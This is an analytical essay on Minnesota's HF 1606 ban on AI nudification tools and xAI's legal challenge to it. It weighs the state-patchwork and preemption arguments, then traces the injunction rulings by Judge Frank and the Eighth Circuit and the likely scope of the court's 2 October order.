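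The argument about AI often relies on cost estimates for data privacy laws. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses roughly $100 billion a year. That was a projection, made when only a few states had such laws. The think tank's funding is a reason to check the estimate's assumptions but does not make it wrong. A bigger problem is that privacy laws affect almost any business that keeps customer records, whereas HF 1606 affects services that can nudify an image, so the privacy figure cannot be scaled down to an estimate for image tools.

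There is even less evidence from Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account of the change, notes that many people in the tech industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody could observe whether they would have. Companies may have spent money preparing for the original law, but that cost would come from the state changing its law, not from conflict between states.

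xAI's account of the restrictions it added for Minnesota users is the only evidence here about an image tool. It suggests that one state's rule can change a product and that a large company can make the change for that state alone. It doesn't show what the change cost, or that xAI delayed any research or new model because of it.

State rules can differ in strictness without contradicting each other. Texas, California and Minnesota all restrict nudification in some way, and a company that switches the function off everywhere will probably satisfy the relevant rules in all three, so it would not need to build a separate version for each state. But users in other states, such as the woman editing her own photograph, would lose the ability to make lawful pictures. A Colorado-style law is more likely to create the burden the order describes, because each state can require its own notices, records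 and reviews.

Supporters of state rules can point out that AI has grown quickly despite them. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and in an order that December, Trump credited federal policy with "trillions of dollars of investments" in the technology. A dramatic slowdown therefore looks unlikely so far, but many of the bills never became law, and investment might have grown even faster without state rules.

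The claim that HF 1606 would slow AI development is mostly unsupported. Its penalties could plausibly make companies withdraw image features or deter small developers from offering them, which would hurt people who have lawful uses for those features, but nobody has shown that the law would slow AI progress more generally. A single national rule as strict as Minnesota's would create most of the same problems, so xAI's complaint about strict liability is more persuasive than the administration's complaint about the number of states regulating AI.

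### The case for states acting first

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try "novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. Sexual deepfakes are a good example, since Minnesota banned sharing them in 2023, two years before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had been in force then, Minnesota might have had to wait for Congress. Congress could also learn from the state's ban on nudification tools, including how many lawful requests companies refuse.

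State officials of both parties have made this argument against preemption. Forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators opposed the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC. The attorneys general pointed to existing state laws, including ones against AI-made explicit images, and objected to removing them when Congress had no replacement. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium. When the Justice Department created its task force, CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that opponents from both parties had disputed the patchwork argument.

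The division only partly follows party lines. Polis, a Democrat, supported the moratorium, while his attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it. Polis had spent two years trying to get his state to fix a law he considered flawed, which may have made him less confident in state experiments than other governors were.

Colorado's experience can support either side. The legislature found problems, negotiated a narrower law and passed it by a large majority before the old one took effect, which is roughly how states should work as laboratories for policy. But the correction took two years and came after a lawsuit from a company that could afford one. A small developer would have had to prepare for the original law or hope that someone else would challenge it.

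Brandeis's argument also assumes that the experiment stays inside the state, which is doubtful for AI. If xAI changed Grok Imagine everywhere because of HF 1606, people in Wisconsin would live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. Limiting the law to images made in Minnesota would reduce that problem, but it would leave a Minnesotan without a remedy if someone in another state nudified her photograph. The legislature therefore had a reason to let people sue where they live.

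Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. Companies would still face different rules, but nobody would lose protection while Congress decided whether to go further. A federal maximum would give companies more certainty and would make sense if Congress had settled who should be liable for a nudified image. It would be harder to justify if Congress had addressed only how companies build their most powerful models, because states would then lose authority over a harm that Congress had not considered.

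## What the courts have decided so far

While Congress debates a national standard, the fate of HF 1606 depends on two federal courts, and neither has decided whether the law is constitutional. They have ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce it in the meantime. xAI lost three times before the trial judge, Donovan Frank, and then won in the appeals court:

| Date in 2026 | Court | What xAI asked for | Result |
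|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court | An emergency order before the law took effect | Refused |
| 4 September | District court | A preliminary injunction | Refused |
| By 9 September | District court | An injunction during the appeal | Refused |
| 2 October | Eighth Circuit | An injunction during the appeal | Granted |

### The test for blocking a state law

The four-part test for a preliminary injunction (likely success, irreparable harm, the balance of harms and the public interest) comes from *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems* (1981). Stras (2026), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, repeated that no single factor decides the matter. But the same court has also held that a judge may deny an injunction solely because the plaintiff has not shown irreparable harm.

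The stricter rule for blocking a statute comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds* (2008), a case about what South Dakota required doctors to tell women before an abortion. The full Eighth Circuit held that the plaintiff must show it is likely to win before the judge weighs the other factors. The court reasoned that elected representatives have presumably thought about a law before passing it, so a judge should not block it lightly on an incomplete record.

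xAI therefore had to show both that it was likely to win and that it faced irreparable harm. Frank found no irreparable harm and stopped there.

### Judge Frank's refusals

Frank's two-page order of 31 July, which AI Challenge Watch links to, is mostly about xAI's delay. The company filed its motion three days before the law was due to take effect. Frank cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which another Minnesota trial judge reasoned that a plaintiff could have challenged a law on the day the state enacted it.

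Frank had also told the two sides to look for an agreement that would keep things as they were until he could hear the motion on a normal schedule. They did not reach one, and he shortened the schedule instead. A promise from the state not to enforce the law for a few weeks might have been enough, since xAI had asked for the emergency order only if Minnesota did not say it would not enforce the law, according to AI Challenge Watch.

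In his ruling of 4 September, Frank again relied mainly on delay. In a passage published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, he wrote that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted more quickly, and that xAI's failure to do so "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. His concluding sentence, quoted by TechSpot, gave only the lack of irreparable harm and the balance of harms as grounds.

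Frank called the constitutional issues "complex", especially given how new the technology is, and said the court would examine them fully as the case went on, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

The finding about the balance of harms depends more on whether the law is constitutional than the finding about delay does. Frank gave weight to the fact that the legislature had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously". The combined vote was 197 to 1, but a large majority does not make a law constitutional, and a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. In a decision the state itself cites, a court recognized this by saying that upholding the legislature's will is in the public interest when its acts "appear harmonious with the Constitution".

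Frank's other reason was the harm to people in the images, including financial and psychological damage. The state's lawyers had told him that people would make more nudified images each day a court kept the law on hold. The harm is real whatever the First Amendment allows, and it is a good reason to be careful about blocking the law, but it does not show how much of the law Minnesota needs to enforce to prevent it.

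xAI filed its notice of appeal the same day. It then asked Frank to block the law during the appeal, which a party normally has to do before asking the higher court. He refused again and stood by his findings on delay and harm, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

### Whether lost speech is irreparable harm

xAI argues that losing the ability to speak is irreparable in itself, because nobody can later compensate people for things they were not allowed to say. It has good authority for this. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about public employees in Illinois who lost their jobs because of their party, three justices of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly "unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". A majority of the Court adopted the statement in 2020.

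The state's lawyers replied that a plaintiff still has to prove harm separately from the violation. They cited two Eighth Circuit decisions from earlier in 2026 that support this general point but fit xAI's situation less well.

The appeal in *Kohls v. Ellison* concerned Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. Mary Franson, a state legislator, had shared an AI-made video of Kamala Harris, then the vice president, without labeling it a parody. She asked for an injunction more than sixteen months after the legislature enacted the ban, which she had voted for. The Eighth Circuit held that the trial judge could deny the injunction because Franson had not adequately explained the delay (Colloton, 2026). Citing *Elrod*, Franson argued that delay should not matter when free speech is at stake. Chief Judge Colloton answered that *Elrod* was not about delay and that the Supreme Court requires reasonable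 diligence even in speech cases.

The other decision, *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), came from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit and concerned campsite leases. Four members of a North Dakota family had criticized a county park board at a public meeting, and the board then declined to renew their leases, two of which went back 27 years. The trial judge found that the family would probably win its retaliation claim, presumed the rest of the injunction test was met because it was a First Amendment case, and barred the board from evicting them. The appeals court threw out the injunction. It held that courts must examine irreparable harm separately, and that the family had not shown money would be inadequate, since it was asking for $450,000.

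The judges pointed out that nobody was stopping the Maixners from speaking at the next meeting, and wrote that not every First Amendment claim involves an immediate loss of those freedoms. They contrasted *Elrod* with a 1983 case in which a magazine seller complained only about the threat of prosecution, without claiming that he would lose the right to sell his magazines.

Which comparison fits depends largely on the injury xAI has in mind. If it is worried only about fines, its position looks like the magazine seller's. If it is complaining that its users can no longer make lawful pictures, *Elrod* is the closer case. That loss was no longer hypothetical by the time Frank ruled, because Grok had already changed in Minnesota, as Ticong noted. The state's lawyers described the change as a reason to think the harm is small, because xAI "can adjust its tool to avoid the issue". That is a fair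 answer to a claim about money but a poor one to a claim about speech, because the adjustment is what stops people from making the pictures.

A court can't fully resolve irreparable harm without taking some view on whether HF 1606 restricts protected speech or only a tool, and both courts have so far left that question open. Minnesota says that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, and therefore none to lose.

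A third Eighth Circuit decision, issued after the state filed its brief, helps xAI. On 20 August, the day after Frank's hearing, the court ruled in *Minnesota Voters Alliance* on a state law against knowingly spreading false information about voting shortly before an election with the intent to stop people from voting. A group that believes some felons are ineligible to vote wanted to keep saying so. Stras concluded that the law probably violated the First Amendment as applied to the group and ordered the trial court to issue an injunction. The opinion lists irreparable harm as part of the test for an injunction but never analyzes it separately.

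That looks inconsistent with *Maixner*, especially since two of the three judges sat on both cases, five weeks apart. The opinion ends by citing the 2012 decision that the trial judge in *Maixner* had relied on for the presumption of harm. The best way to reconcile the two cases is to say that a law directly forbidding protected speech causes irreparable harm almost by definition, while losing a campsite in retaliation for speech does not. xAI would say HF 1606 directly forbids protected speech. The comparison is imperfect, because the group in that case was defending its own political speech.

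### Money and delay

If the law turned out to be unconstitutional, xAI probably couldn't recover money from the state for subscribers it had lost in Minnesota because of it, although the state claims that any financial loss is "readily compensable with damages." xAI sued Ellison in his official capacity, and states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. The Eighth Circuit held in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996) that a threat of unrecoverable economic loss counts as irreparable harm.

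xAI would still need evidence of such a loss. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office complained that it had offered only one short declaration with no concrete figures, and an injunction requires more than a bare prediction. A count of lost Minnesota subscribers would have been easy for the company to produce.

Delay is the state's better argument, though the facts favor it less than they did in *Kohls*. xAI sued 81 days after Governor Walz signed the bill, before the law could hurt the company. In *Kohls*, Franson waited about six times as long, and the ban she challenged arguably covered her videos throughout. When a plaintiff puts up with a law for a year, a judge has good reason to doubt that it is causing an emergency. xAI's fault was instead to leave the judge very little time by suing just before the law took effect. The state's lawyers accused xAI of "manufacturing an unnecessary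 emergency", which seems fair given the company's size and how early others sued over Minnesota's prediction-market ban.

Frank's refusal to act overnight on 31 July could be penalty enough for xAI leaving him too little time. By September he had a full set of briefs and had held a hearing. After that, the delay was mainly evidence of how worried xAI was. It is little evidence about users who would like to edit their own photographs, because they had no part in the company's decision about when to sue. The state could answer that those users are free to bring their own lawsuit.

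xAI disputed the finding of delay in its appeal, MPR News reported. The company does not have to show that Frank was wrong about every fact. It does have to show that he abused his discretion, or that he made a legal error, which the appeals court reviews without deferring to him. *Kohls* shows how hard the first of those can be.

### The order of 2 October

By mid-September, xAI had taken its request to block the law to the Eighth Circuit, according to *xAI Continuing To Try To Block Minnesota’s New AI “Nudification” Law* (Carmenaty, 2026). Minnesota opposed it. On 2 October, the court granted xAI's request in one sentence, without giving reasons. The hold lasts while the appeal proceeds, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If the appeal ends before the lawsuit does, xAI will need a new order to stay protected.

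Appeals courts sometimes explain such orders. In January 2026 the Eighth Circuit suspended an injunction that protected people who observe and protest immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Judges Bobby Shepherd and David Stras wrote that the injunction was "unlikely to survive" the government's appeal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota* (2026). The government wanted to lift an injunction, while xAI wanted to obtain one, but both requests require judges to estimate who will win the appeal.

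If the court applied the usual test in xAI's case, the judges probably thought the company had a good chance on appeal and faced some irreparable harm without an order. They almost certainly disagreed with Frank about harm, because his finding alone would have been enough to refuse the order. Their view of the First Amendment claim is much less clear. They may consider HF 1606 unconstitutional, or they may have thought that Frank put too much weight on the 81 days and that the constitutional question was close enough to keep the law on hold until a court decided it.

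An order like this also doesn't bind the judges who decide the appeal, and they may not be the judges who issued it. They will have full briefs and more time, and could still rule for Minnesota.

### Whom the order protects

The 2 October order probably blocks enforcement only against xAI, although most headlines described it as blocking the law. In July the company had asked Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI", and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that go further than the plaintiffs need. The Eighth Circuit cited *CASA* in *Minnesota Voters Alliance* when it limited the injunction to the group and its members. News reports do not reproduce the order's wording, so a broader order is possible but would be surprising.

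If the order is limited to xAI, Ellison can still seek penalties from an app that exists only to undress people in images. The order would then restrict enforcement less than people might think from the headlines, though Grok is far more popular than most such apps.

xAI isn't completely protected either. The defendant is the attorney general, and an injunction binds the parties, their agents and people acting together with them. A woman who finds a nudified picture of herself is none of these. HF 1606 lets her sue the company on her own, and nothing reported about the order would stop her, although xAI could raise its First Amendment arguments in her case.

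It is also unclear whether Minnesota could penalize xAI for violations during the injunction if the company eventually loses. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a temporary injunction stops a state from enforcing a law but does not make violations during that period lawful. Two other justices disagreed, and the Court did not settle the point. On Stevens's view, Ellison or a successor could later seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use while the order was in force, so a cautious company might leave the feature off in Minnesota. News reports on the order do not mention whether xAI has turned it back on.

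### Whether the Justice Department's filing mattered

There is no sign that either court relied on the department's statement of interest. Frank's first refusal came 18 days before the department filed it, and the passages that reporters and Ellison's office quoted from his September ruling don't mention it.

The department's support could have mattered more in the Eighth Circuit, because judges estimating xAI's chances would have had a reason to read the department's comparison with federal law. But the court gave no reasons for its order, so it is unclear whether they did. The department may have helped xAI win, or xAI's own brief and the judges' August decision in *Minnesota Voters Alliance* may have persuaded them.

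### The motion to dismiss and the appeal

The state's motion to dismiss the whole lawsuit is still undecided, as far as public reports show. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked Frank to postpone it until he had ruled on the injunction, and he agreed on 1 September. AI Challenge Watch says the motion was postponed "pending appeal", although nobody had appealed by then. If that is right, the motion will wait for the Eighth Circuit's decision. If the postponement lasted only as long as the parties had asked, it ended on 4 September and Frank could rule at any time.

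The motion could produce the first decision on the constitutional questions, because Minnesota argues in it both that xAI lacks standing and that the law is valid. In *Kohls*, Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, argued that he had standing because the deepfake ban discouraged other people from sharing his work. Colloton rejected this because Kohls had no evidence that it had discouraged anyone. xAI would likewise need evidence about its users if it relied on injuries to them. But xAI also faces penalties itself, the kind of direct injury Kohls lacked.

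On the appeal, the Eighth Circuit has several options:

- It could uphold Frank's ruling because of the delay, as it did in *Kohls*, and say nothing about the First Amendment.
- It could reject his findings on harm and send the case back for him to consider whether xAI is likely to win.
- It could decide that question itself and order an injunction, as it did in *Minnesota Voters Alliance*.

Only the last would give the guidance on AI and free speech that Kosseff hopes for. The lawyer for the plaintiffs in *Kohls* told the judges that his clients hoped for the same thing. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it does not need to decide. He also pointed out that the plaintiffs had left their case idle for a year while they appealed, when the trial court could probably have moved it toward a final ruling. xAI and Minnesota risk the same result if the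 motion to dismiss waits for the appeal.

No decision, argument date or Justice Department brief in the appeal has been widely reported since 2 October, nor has any amendment to HF 1606. Without a special session, the legislature cannot change the law until its next regular session starts in January 2027. By early December, the order had kept the state from enforcing the law against xAI for about two months, and the law had been in force against the company for about as long before that.
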